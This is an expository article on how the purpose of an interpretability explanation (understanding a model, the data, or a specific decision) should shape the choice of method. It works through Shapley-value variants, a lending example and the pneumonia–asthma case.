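# Explaining a Model, Its Data or a Decision: How the Goal of Interpretability Determines the Method

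## Three questions an explanation can answer

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to make models, and what they have learned from data, understandable to people. Much of this work is also called explainable AI. Explanations range from short lists of if-then rules to heat maps laid over photographs, and people want them for different reasons. An engineer wants to find a fault in a model. A biologist wants to know which genes matter in a disease and has no interest in the model itself. Someone whose loan application was just refused wants to know what to do about it. An explanation that is correct for the engineer can mislead the biologist and may not help the applicant, so it is necessary to decide what an explanation is for before choosing a method.

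### Model, data and decision

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. Suppose a bank's records show whether each past borrower repaid, along with a few facts from the application form, such as age, income and account balance. Each of those facts is a feature, an input variable of the model. Training searches for a function $f$ whose scores are close to the recorded outcomes. After training, the function stays fixed, and the bank can apply it to new applicants. The function takes an applicant's features as a list of $d$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and returns a single number, $f(x)$, such as the estimated probability that the applicant will repay.

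The bank still has to turn that number into a decision. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the bank sets a threshold $t$. Applicants whose score is at or above $t$ get the loan and the rest do not. With $t = 0.5$, a score of 0.44 means a refusal. The bank could lower the threshold without changing the model. In other settings there is no fixed rule, and a doctor or a judge weighs the score against whatever else they know.

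The data-generating process is the real-world process that produced the features and outcomes in the records. In lending, it includes how people earn and lose their income, and also whom the bank accepted in the past, since repayment is recorded only for people who got a loan. A model learns only from the records, and mistaking its patterns for facts about the process can be dangerous. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of 14,199 pneumonia patients in which researchers fitted a model to predict each patient's risk of death from 46 features. The model assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals knew this and treated asthmatic patients aggressively, and as a result they died less often than other patients.

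Having asthma lowers the model's estimate, and patients with asthma did die less often in these records, but asthma does not protect people with pneumonia. A doctor who must choose whom to admit also needs to know that the low estimate holds only for patients who get the aggressive care, so sending them home because of it would make it wrong.

### The three goals

The predictive goal is to explain how a particular trained model arrives at its outputs, whether or not those outputs are right. For example, someone might ask why the bank's model gave an applicant a score of 0.44. The answer concerns only the model $f$. If training has produced an absurd rule, a correct explanation shows that rule rather than a more sensible substitute. In the pneumonia case, the engineers needed to see the asthma effect that no doctor would believe.

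The descriptive goal is to use a trained model to learn about relationships in the data and the process that produced them. A bank's economist might ask what sets borrowers who repay apart from those who do not. The model is a tool for answering that question, and another model that fitted the data equally well would do. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Goals of Interpretability* describes researchers who used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the yields of almond orchards from fertiliser use and other features. They also wanted to know how these features related to the yield, which forecasts alone would not have told them. Such relationships are normally associations. Murdoch and colleagues point out that a pattern extracted from a model may suggest a cause, but confirming it takes the separate methods of causal inference and, ultimately, experiments.

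The decision-relevant goal is to give someone what they need to understand, contest, change or make a specific decision. For example, someone might ask, "What would I have to change to get the loan?" The person asking may be the decision subject, whom the decision is about, or the decision-maker, who makes it with a model's help. Günther and colleagues give the examples of a loan applicant who wants to know whether earning more would be enough and a doctor who wants to know how a change in a patient's blood pressure would alter the predicted outcome. Such answers depend on things outside $f$, including the threshold and what the applicant is able to change. Telling a refused 32-year-old applicant that age counted most against them may describe the model accurately, but they can't change their age.

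Karimi (2026), in *Position*, similarly divides explanation methods by whether they address the data ("What?"), the model ("How?") or the decision ("Why (not)?"). For example, "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a question about the data, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about the decision. These categories do not quite match the three goals. Karimi classes the question of why a model produced a specific output for a given input as one about the decision, but it belongs to the predictive goal if the person asking wants only to understand the model. One can accept this division without accepting Karimi's much stronger claim that all of these questions are causal and that answering them fully requires a true causal model of the system.

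### Where the distinction came from

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that researchers regularly called their models interpretable without defining the term, and argued that it covers several distinct ideas. Lipton collected the aims researchers had given for wanting interpretability: trust in a model, the discovery of causes, confidence that a model will work in conditions unlike those of its training, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fair and ethical decisions. Training rewards a model for accurate predictions on data like those it has seen. The aims differ, but in each case people ask for an interpretation because that kind of accuracy leaves out something they care about.

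A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It has a reputation for being easy to interpret because anyone can read the weights. In one of Lipton's examples, a linear model predicts the risk of catching flu, and one of its features is whether a person has been vaccinated. The weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the other features include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system, presumably because people at high risk are also more likely to get vaccinated. Either weight exactly describes how its model uses vaccination, but anyone who read the positive weight as a finding about vaccines would wrongly conclude that they raise the risk of flu.

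Lipton concluded that any claim about interpretability should specify a definition, and that papers that explain an already trained model should state an objective and give evidence of meeting it. Lipton also remarked that hardly any published work dealt with contestability, a person's chance to challenge a decision, which comes close to saying that researchers had neglected the decision-relevant goal.

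The vagueness persisted after this complaint. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) found that research "often conflates two goals of model analysis", auditing a model and drawing scientific conclusions from it, which are the same as the predictive and descriptive goals. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, argued that the true target of most interpretability algorithms is ambiguous. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) defined the field as producing human-understandable insights into any of three things: "data, the learned model, or the model output".

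Murdoch and colleagues had meanwhile proposed standards for judging an interpretation. Their terms are now common, and two of them can cause confusion because they sound like two of the goals but mean something else. In their framework, an analysis goes from the data to a model and from the model to an interpretation, and each step can introduce error. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data. Besides a good average, they want errors not to be concentrated in one group of cases, and the model not to change dramatically when it is trained on a slightly smaller sample. Descriptive accuracy is how faithfully the interpretation captures the relationships the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem that audience cares about.

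| Standard in Murdoch and colleagues | What it compares | Goal with a similar name | What that goal explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive accuracy | The model with the data | Predictive goal | A model's outputs, right or wrong |
| Descriptive accuracy | The interpretation with the model | Descriptive goal | Relationships in the data and the process behind them |
| Relevancy | The interpretation with an audience's needs | Decision-relevant goal | One specific decision |

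Despite its name, descriptive accuracy, which means fidelity to the model, matters most for the predictive goal. Predictive accuracy hardly matters for that goal, since even a very inaccurate model can have a faithful explanation. The descriptive goal needs both kinds of accuracy, because errors accumulate when the model misrepresents the data and the interpretation then misrepresents the model. Relevancy applies to much more than decisions. In genomics, Murdoch and colleagues note, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model, and the biologist may have no decision to make.

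The standards can also conflict. Murdoch and colleagues describe a model of stroke risk, fitted to the records of 12,586 patients, that consists of seven if-then statements. A doctor can work through it by hand, so its descriptive accuracy is very high, and its predictions were also competitive. But on harder data such as images, a model that simple would usually fit worse, and the analyst has to trade some predictive accuracy for descriptive accuracy, or the reverse. How much to trade depends on what the audience needs. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that descriptive accuracy can take priority in a fairness audit.

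### The Shapley value

Many methods explain a prediction by feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to that prediction. This is easy for a linear model, because each feature adds its own amount regardless of the others. In most modern models, the features interact. For example, a low account balance may count heavily against someone with a low income but barely affect someone with a high income, so it is unclear how much of the prediction to attribute to the balance. The most popular way to divide the credit comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share the gains from cooperation.

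Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. Write $D$ for the set of all employees and $v(S)$ for the profit when only the group $S$ comes to work. Employee $i$'s marginal contribution to that group is the extra profit when $i$ joins it, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. This amount differs from group to group, since a second electrician adds less than the first. The Shapley value is a weighted average of the marginal contributions over every group that $i$ could join:

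$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

If the employees arrive one at a time, the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. With three employees, $i$ arrives first in a third of the orders, last in another third, and second, after one particular colleague, in a sixth. The Shapley value is therefore what $i$ adds on arrival, averaged over all orders.

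When the goal is to explain a prediction, features replace employees, and $v(S)$ becomes the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Suppose the bank's model has two features, income and balance, and its average score over all applicants is 0.70. For one applicant, the expected score is 0.60 given income alone, 0.50 given balance alone and 0.44 given both. If income comes first, it lowers the score by 0.10, and balance then lowers it by another 0.16. If balance comes first, it lowers the score by 0.20, and income then lowers it by another 0.06. Averaging over the two orders gives −0.08 for income and −0.18 for balance. These sum to −0.26, the difference between this applicant's score of 0.44 and the average of 0.70.

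In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought Shapley values into wide use for explaining predictions, under the name SHAP. They proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have three properties at once: the scores and the base value add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution rises or stays the same whichever other features are present. The formula runs over all subsets of features, and twenty features have more than a million subsets, so most programs sample them or exploit the structure of a particular type of model.

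### Leaving a feature out

Unlike a company whose employees can stay at home, a model can't run with a feature absent, because the function $f$ needs a number in every slot. The formula above doesn't specify what to put in the slots of the unknown features, so anyone computing $v(S)$ has to decide this first. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe this choice as the answer to the question "What does feature absence mean?"

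The simplest choice is a fixed baseline, such as zero for every unknown feature. Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary the result can be, using a linear model with height, weight and gender as inputs. When male is coded as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of zero. When male is coded as 1 and the model is adjusted to give identical predictions, the same man's gender gets −10, because zero now means female. Researchers therefore often average the model's output over many replacement values instead, and the two main versions of the Shapley value differ in where those values come from.

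An interventional attribution fills in the unknown features without regard to their correlation with the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the applicant's own values on the known features, and $X_{\bar S}$ for values of the remaining features drawn from the whole population. If the only known feature is an income of 50,000 dollars, the program pairs that income with the balance of every past applicant, runs the model on each pair and averages the scores. Some of these pairs combine a modest income with a millionaire's bank balance, and hardly any real people have both.

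An observational attribution fills in the unknown features with values that are likely given the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

For the same applicant, the program now uses only balances that people earning about 50,000 dollars tend to have. This is difficult because a data set may contain only one person with a given exact value, or none. Chen and colleagues give the example of conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet. The program therefore has to fit a second model of how the features are related, whose quality is hard to check.

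A two-feature example from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two always have the same value in the data. The model returns the first feature and ignores the second: $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. The calculation below is for an input where both features are 1.

| | Interventional | Observational |
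|---|---|---|
| $v$ with neither feature known | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $v$ with only $x_1$ known | 1 | 1 |
| $v$ with only $x_2$ known | 1/2 | 1 |
| $v$ with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 0 | 1/4 |

The two columns differ because of the third row. Setting $x_2$ to 1 while drawing $x_1$ at random does not affect the output, so the interventional value of the second feature is zero. Observing that $x_2$ is 1 reveals that $x_1$ must also be 1, which makes the output certain, so the observational version splits the credit equally. Both columns are calculated correctly, and each adds up to one half, but they contain different estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity that a method is meant to estimate, stated before the method is chosen. Janzing and colleagues regard the quarter in the last row as a mistake, while Chen, Janizek and colleagues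 (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version depends on the application.

The two formulas for $v(S)$ agree when the features are independent of one another, because knowing some features then doesn't change which values are likely for the others. The 2020 paper illustrates this with the model $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, in which every feature has an average of zero, and an input where all three equal 1. With independent features, both versions give attributions of 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third features instead follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, the interventional values stay the same, but the observational ones become 1, 2.4 and 2.6. The total is still 6, but the attributions of the two correlated features are closer together. Real features such as income and account balance are seldom independent, so the choice usually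 matters in practice.

The terminology is confusing. Many authors call the interventional version "marginal" and the observational one "conditional". "Interventional" also suggests an experiment on the world, but as Janzing and colleagues stress, the intervention is on the numbers that go into the program and involves no claim about what would happen if a person's actual income changed. A chart headed "SHAP values" may show either quantity. Lundberg and Lee defined their values in the observational way, but because those are hard to compute, they approximated them by assuming independent features, which yields the interventional ones. For models built from decision trees, SHAP methods exist in both versions.

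## Working out which goal a question has

People who explain models often choose a method before they have decided what they want to know. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Respondents could name several goals. 58.8% wanted to understand patterns in data, the same share wanted to increase trust, and 52.9% wanted to debug a model. As reasons for choosing a method, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation and 47.1% cited popularity, while 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it. The sample is small, and people who like these methods may have been more willing to answer. Practitioners also get little help from the research literature. When the same team had a language model classify 617 conference papers on explainability, only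 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve.

People can usually work out a question's goal without knowing much about methods. They can imagine changing something, such as the model or the rule for approving a loan, and ask whether the right answer would change too.

### The procedure

1. Write the question down as a full sentence. "Which features matter?" is too short, because it leaves out what they are supposed to matter to.
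2. Imagine replacing the model with an equally accurate one that uses other features. If the right answer would change, the question is about the model. If the right answer must stay the same, the question is about the data.
3. Imagine moving the cut-off, or changing what the person is able to do. If the right answer would change, the question is about the decision, even if it would also change with the model.
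4. Name the estimand, and only then choose a method.

The replacement test in step 2 works because many models can fit the same records equally well. Chen and colleagues point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that a biologist cares about the process that generated the data, which many models may represent equally well. The biologist therefore has no reason to prefer one model's account of the genes to another's. A loan applicant, however, needs an account of the bank's model, because only that model affects the loan.

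The test applies to the correct answer to a question, not to a method's output. Suppose a researcher asks what the data contain, and the chosen method ranks the features differently for each of five equally good models. The question is still about the data, and the changing rankings are a sign that the method measures something else.

The cut-off test in step 3 is necessary because decision questions usually depend on the model too, so a reader using only the replacement test would assign them the predictive goal. Attributions don't depend on the cut-off. The applicant in the earlier example, who scored 0.44, had attributions of −0.08 for income and −0.18 for balance, and these would be the same if the bank lowered its cut-off to 0.4 and granted the loan.

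Step 4 turns the question into a quantity to estimate, called the estimand. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) separates the estimand from the estimator, the procedure that approximates it from data. A better estimator or a larger data set brings the result closer to the estimand, but if the estimand is wrong, the result is only a more precise answer to the wrong question. According to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), the same data can support a descriptive summary, a prediction or a causal comparison, so the analyst has to name the estimand before choosing a model.

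For a question about the data, naming the estimand includes deciding whether the question is about association or cause. Freiesleben (2023), in *What does explainable AI explain?*, classifies explanations by whether they concern the model or the phenomenon it represents, and by whether they are associative or causal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds questions to ask of any finding once it has an estimand: under what assumptions the data could determine that quantity, how uncertain the estimate is, and which rival explanations the finding rules out.

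### A worked example

Suppose a lender records two features for each applicant, credit history $X_1$ and savings $X_2$. Both are on a scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, so people with good credit histories tend to have savings. A numerical measure of repayment depends on both:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + \text{noise}$$

The noise has a mean of 0 and is independent of the two features, which count equally in this process. The lender's model, however, uses only one of them:

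$$f(x) = 1.8\,x_1$$

The number 1.8 comes from the correlation. Among people with a credit history of $x_1$, average savings are $0.8\,x_1$, so average repayment is $x_1 + 0.8\,x_1 = 1.8\,x_1$. The lender's model is therefore the best prediction from credit history alone. By symmetry, $g(x) = 1.8\,x_2$ is the best prediction from savings alone, and it is equally accurate. Step 2 uses $g$ as the replacement.

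The lender approves scores of −0.9 or more. One applicant has below-average values on both features, $(-1, -1)$, and gets a score of −1.8, so the lender refuses them. Three people want to know which feature mattered.

An engineer at the lender asks, "How did the model get from its average score of 0 to −1.8 for this applicant?" This question is about the model, and a Shapley value is a reasonable estimand. The table gives the expected score for each set of known features, under both ways of filling in the unknown ones.

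| | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ with neither feature known | 0 | 0 |
| $v$ with only credit history known | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| $v$ with only savings known | 0 | −1.44 |
| $v$ with both known | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Shapley value of credit history | −1.8 | −1.08 |
| Shapley value of savings | 0 | −0.72 |

As in the earlier example of two identical features, the two versions differ only in the row where just the unused feature, savings, is known. The interventional version draws credit history from the whole population, whose average is 0, so the expected score stays at 0. The observational version draws it from people who also have savings of −1. Their average credit history is −0.8, so the expected score is $1.8 \times (-0.8) = -1.44$.

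Each feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the score over the two orders. In the interventional version, credit history lowers the score by 1.8 in either order, and savings never change it. In the observational version, credit history lowers the score by 1.8 if it comes first and by 0.36 if it comes second, which averages to 1.08. Savings lower it by 1.44 if they come first and don't change it if they come second, which averages to 0.72. For linear models, Chen and colleagues compute the interventional version more simply by multiplying a feature's weight by the difference between its value and its mean. This gives $1.8 \times (-1 - 0) = -1.8$ for credit history and $0 \times (-1 - 0) = 0$ for savings.

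An economist asks, "How much does each feature tell us about repayment that the other does not?" This question is about the data. One suitable estimand is a feature importance, a score for how much a feature matters to predictive performance over a whole population: the increase in average squared error when someone drops the feature from the full model and refits. The full model, $X_1 + X_2$, leaves only the noise. Without savings, the best refitted model is $1.8\,X_1$, and its error beyond the noise is

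$$\operatorname{Var}(X_2 - 0.8\,X_1) = 1 + 0.64 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.36$$

Dropping credit history instead adds the same 0.36 to the error. Refitting the model after dropping a feature is part of the estimand. If the economist fixed savings at their average and kept the old weight on credit history, the error would rise by 1, because that weight could not adjust to compensate for the missing feature.

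The applicant asks, "What would have to change for me to get the loan?" This question is about the decision. The condition for approval is $1.8\,x_1 \geq -0.9$, so credit history has to rise from −1 to −0.5. Savings have no effect. If the lender moved the cut-off to −1.35, a credit history of −0.75 would be enough, but the attributions and importances would not change. If the applicant can't improve their credit history before they need the money, no change open to them would get them the loan in time.

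The next table applies the replacement test to all of these quantities. Each pair lists credit history first and savings second.

| Quantity | Lender's model, $1.8\,x_1$ | Replacement, $1.8\,x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional attributions | −1.8 and 0 | 0 and −1.8 |
| Observational attributions | −1.08 and −0.72 | −0.72 and −1.08 |
| Error added by dropping a feature from the full model and refitting | 0.36 and 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.36 |
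| Change needed for approval | Credit history up to −0.5 | Savings up to −0.5 |

Only the added error is the same in both columns. The observational attributions change, although people often recommend them for learning about data. Within each column they are unequal, in a ratio of three to two, although the two features are symmetric in the data. The observational version accounts for the correlation between the features, but it still averages the output of $f$, which doesn't depend on savings. An observational attribution can therefore describe the data only as well as the model does. For the full model $X_1 + X_2$, which gives this applicant a score of −2, it gives each feature −1.

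All three answers are correct, but each would mislead one of the other people. An economist who read −1.8 and 0 as facts about borrowers would conclude that savings are irrelevant to repayment. An applicant told that the two features are equally important might save for a year and be refused again.

### The pneumonia case

The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records shows the same confusion where a wrong answer could kill someone. In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe what happened. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one data set their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum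 of features into a probability. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor.)

Another system in the project learned readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. It learned this because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The researchers were confident that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected for asthma, but they feared the networks had also learned similar patterns that nobody could see, perhaps one for pregnant women. They used logistic regression instead because they could inspect and change its weights.

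Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, in which about 11% of the patients had died. They fitted a generalised additive model, which adds together a separate curve for each feature, and included ten terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original project had not noticed the last two effects, and the researchers suspected that early or aggressive treatment explained them too.

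"Why does the model give asthmatic patients a low risk?" is a question about the model, and the answer is in its asthma term. "Did patients with asthma die less often in these records?" is about the data. The rule learner, logistic regression and the additive model all found this pattern, so researchers had in effect carried out the replacement test. "Can this asthmatic patient safely go home?" is about the decision, because the answer depends on which kinds of care are available and can't be read from the model's estimate.

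*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls what such a model estimates "risk under current care", and a low value can't justify giving less of that care. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) similarly describes the case as a model applied to the wrong question. The model estimated how likely a patient was to survive with the usual inpatient care, but its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. The original researchers had explicitly assumed that the two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients, but later accounts of the case left this out.

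Finding the right estimand takes some care even after someone has noticed the mismatch. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) proposes as the estimand the risk of death if all patients received the same quality of care. That quantity would show who is most seriously ill, but a doctor choosing between home and hospital needs the patient's risk under each option, because a patient who would do equally badly in both places gains little from admission. Van Geloven and colleagues call such estimates "predictions under interventions". Making them outside randomised trials requires causal inference.

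Researchers disagree about the remedy. Caruana and colleagues suggest repairing the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Murdoch and colleagues also present the case as a success, because an interpretable model let researchers find and correct an error. Lasko and colleagues object that the repair treats a mismatch between model and question as a fault in the model. They are right that the model wasn't at fault, since the asthma term accurately described the records. Editing the term makes the model less faithful to those records, and the model still doesn't estimate the risk at home, because every other term also reflects hospital care and the new value for asthma comes from judgement. However, sending patients home at random to collect better data would usually be unethical, and people noticed the mismatch only because they could read the model.

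Caruana (2022) later gave a similar diagnosis to Lasko's in lecture slides, saying that whether a model is correct depends on what it is used for. The original pneumonia model is correct for a health insurer that wants to forecast deaths under existing care, but it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

The pneumonia case also differs from the loan because the patient wants to change the outcome, whereas the applicant wants to change the score that determines the loan. Changing a model's input may reveal nothing about how to change the outcome. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of a model of cardiovascular disease fitted to the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the prediction to 8%. This correctly describes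 the model, but it is a bad reason to stop the medication, because doctors had most likely prescribed it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raised their risk and which the model did not include.

### How researchers draw the distinction

Chen and colleagues argued in 2020 that the choice between two versions of the Shapley value depends on the application. At the time, some researchers argued for one version in general, and others regarded the existence of two as a fundamental problem with the whole approach. For a bank explaining why it refused a loan, Chen and colleagues wanted attributions that are "true to the model", which favours the interventional version. They thought a biologist looking for genes that affect a disease needs attributions that are "true to the data", which favours the observational version. Their experiments with loan records and gene measurements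 supported the matching choice in each setting.

The worked example supports their main point, since no single pair of attributions could serve both the engineer and the economist. But it also shows that "true to the data" is an overstatement, because the observational attributions changed when the lender changed models. With only two categories, Chen and colleagues have no separate one for explaining a decision, so they count an applicant who wants to know what to change as someone who needs an explanation of the model. In the example, the interventional attributions identify the right feature, but an applicant who knows only that credit history contributed −1.8 can't tell that a rise of 0.5 would be enough.

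Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, also reject the idea of a single best explanation method, and insist that any method should serve at least one stated purpose. But they are uneasy about the phrase "true to the model". Interventional attribution methods run the model on unrealistic combinations of features, where it had no training data and where equally accurate models may give very different predictions. Freiesleben and König accept that this is informative for debugging or testing robustness, but argue that for most other purposes people want to know how the model behaves on the kind of input it learned from. Even a question about the model should therefore specify which inputs it covers.

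*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, by Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, explains the confusion by comparing an auditor with a scientist. The auditor is sceptical of the model and checks it against known facts or norms that it ought to respect. The scientist has to trust the model, hoping that it has captured something the scientist doesn't yet know. An auditor may legitimately care about a single internal component or the model's behaviour on impossible inputs, even though neither need correspond to anything in the world. The paper argues that many disputes about counterintuitive explanations arise because researchers have not said whether they are auditing a model or trying to learn from it.

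They also offer a check for step 4. After turning a question about the world into a formal quantity, the scientist should ask whether the best possible predictor could help answer it. If it couldn't, no model trained on real data will either. In the lending example, the best predictor is $X_1 + X_2$. Together with the distribution of the features, it determines how average repayment differs between people with high and low savings. Without further assumptions, it can't determine whether persuading someone to save more would make them more likely to repay.

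Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, approach the problem from the mathematics. A mean or a median reduces a large collection of numbers to one. An explanation does something similar to a model, and Bordt and colleagues call it a statistic of a function:

$$F(f, P, x) = (s_1, \dots, s_k)$$

In words, $F$ takes a function $f$ such as the lender's model, a probability distribution $P$ over inputs, and one particular input $x$, and returns a list of $k$ numbers. Shapley values fit this definition. The economist's 0.36 depends only on the joint distribution of features and repayment, not on the lender's function, so it is a statistic of a probability distribution. The replacement test makes the same distinction. Answering a decision question can also require knowing what the person is able to change, which is not in the formula.

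For Bordt and colleagues, a statistic has an interpretation only if it formalises an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear, so not every statistic is a useful explanation. They compare explanations with the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Scientists often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, even though its correct meaning is well established. Explanations with no established meaning are even easier to misread. For example, people have assumed that a classifier is fair because a protected feature such as race has an attribution of zero. But savings have an interventional attribution of zero in the lender's model, which rejects most people with low savings because they tend to have poor credit histories.

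Bordt and colleagues say that counterfactual explanations have an interpretation because they show what would need to change to get a different prediction. They say feature attributions lack one because the various methods are all supposed to show which features are "important" but give very different answers. This seems too harsh on an attribution whose estimand someone has stated exactly. In the lending example, −1.8 and 0 have a clear meaning as interventional attributions of $f$, and the problem arises only when someone labels them "importance" in a chart. But their practical advice to ask which specific questions one can answer with a given model or statistic, instead of whether a model is interpretable, fits the procedure well.

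Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, distinguish a narrow view of explainable AI, on which it explains AI systems themselves, from a broad view, on which it may also explain the real-world reasons why a system succeeds. Some methods fit both views. LIME, for example, approximates a complicated model near one input with a simpler model and reports which features count most there. An engineer can use the result to understand individual outputs, and a scientist who trusts the model can look across many results for patterns that point to a mechanism in the world.

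Boge and Mosig use data planing as an example of a method that fits only the broad view. Particle physicists had trained a neural network to separate signals from background, and wanted to know whether it had learned certain physical quantities on its own. When they statistically removed the information about those quantities from the data, the network's performance collapsed. This showed what information the network had relied on, but not how it stored or processed that information. The name of a method doesn't reliably indicate the goal of an analysis, because the same LIME output can be part of either an audit or a scientific study.

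### Can the goals be separated?

The three goals can be hard to separate, because explaining the model seems to be part of the other two. The scientist learns about the world by examining a model, and the applicant's options depend on what the model computes. Boge's *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* describes this nesting. The proximate aim of an explanation method is to explain some aspect of a model, while the ultimate aim depends on the setting. In medical practice it may be to save lives, in law to establish who is responsible, and in science to understand a phenomenon. In one of Boge's hypothetical examples, a hiring system ranks an applicant called April last, perhaps because she is a Black woman. An explanation that exposes the reason is about the model, but its purpose is to make the person who relied on the ranking accountable for it.

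Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues insist on separating audit from inference, but they accept that the two interact and say that a scientist should rely on a model only after several rounds of auditing and improvement. An audit that comes before an inference can still have a different estimand. Yao (2021) makes a similar point in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, which sorts explanations into four types according to what each allows people to change. One type may depend on another, but none can replace the others. A developer who has to repair a model's internal workings and an official who has to justify using it at all need different explanations, even if the official relies on the developer's findings.

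The two versions of the Shapley value can also give the same numbers. For the full model $X_1 + X_2$, both give this applicant −1 and −1, which reflects the equal roles of the features in the data. Chen and colleagues note that analysts can use this by training a model that spreads its weight across correlated features, so that interventional attributions serve the descriptive goal quite well. One chart may therefore be the right answer to both questions. The questions still differ, because different events would make their answers wrong. If a programming error made the lender's software ignore savings, the right answer to the engineer's question would change, but not the answer to the economist's.

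The three goals remain distinct even if all explanations are causal and one complete causal model can answer every question, a possibility Karimi raises. Karimi's theorem states that the true causal model is sufficient to answer questions about the data, the model and the decision, assuming among other things that there are no unmeasured common causes. Medical records easily violate that assumption, as the cardiovascular model shows. Even where it holds, someone with the complete causal model would still need to know which kind of question they were answering, because Karimi defines a correct answer differently for each. Questions about the data require the right distribution, questions about the model require the right effects of interventions, and questions about a decision require the right counterfactual outcome.

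The objection has more force against the decision-relevant goal, which has no domain of facts of its own. The applicant's answer combines a fact about the model with the cut-off, and the pneumonia patient's answer depends on what would happen in the world under each kind of care. The goal also covers more than one question. Freiesleben and König point out that a counterfactual explanation meant to help someone get a better decision should leave out age, because nobody can become younger, but one meant to help them contest the decision can include it, because age discrimination may be a good reason to complain. The practical solution is to split a decision question into parts and name an estimand for each.

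The replacement test can be unreliable because it assumes that the data stay the same when the model changes. This is true of existing records but may be false of future ones. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a "prediction paradox" in medicine, in which doctors who use predictions to choose treatments change the practice on which the predictions were based. Lending has a similar problem. Once the lender uses $f$, it approves only people with a credit history of −0.5 or better, and it will have repayment records for nobody else. If the economist repeated the analysis on those records with linear models, dropping savings would still add 0.36 to the error, but dropping credit history would add only about 0.26, because credit histories now vary less. If the lender used the replacement model $g$ instead, these two numbers would be swapped. When a model is already in use, the estimand of a question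 about the data must therefore also specify the population, such as all applicants or only approved ones.

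## Explaining a model's predictions

A question about a model is in one respect easier to investigate than a question about the data, because anyone with access to the trained function $f$ can run it on any input, including inputs that no real person could have. Most methods for explaining predictions make use of this, and the main objection to them is that they rely too heavily on unrealistic inputs.

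### When the model itself needs explaining

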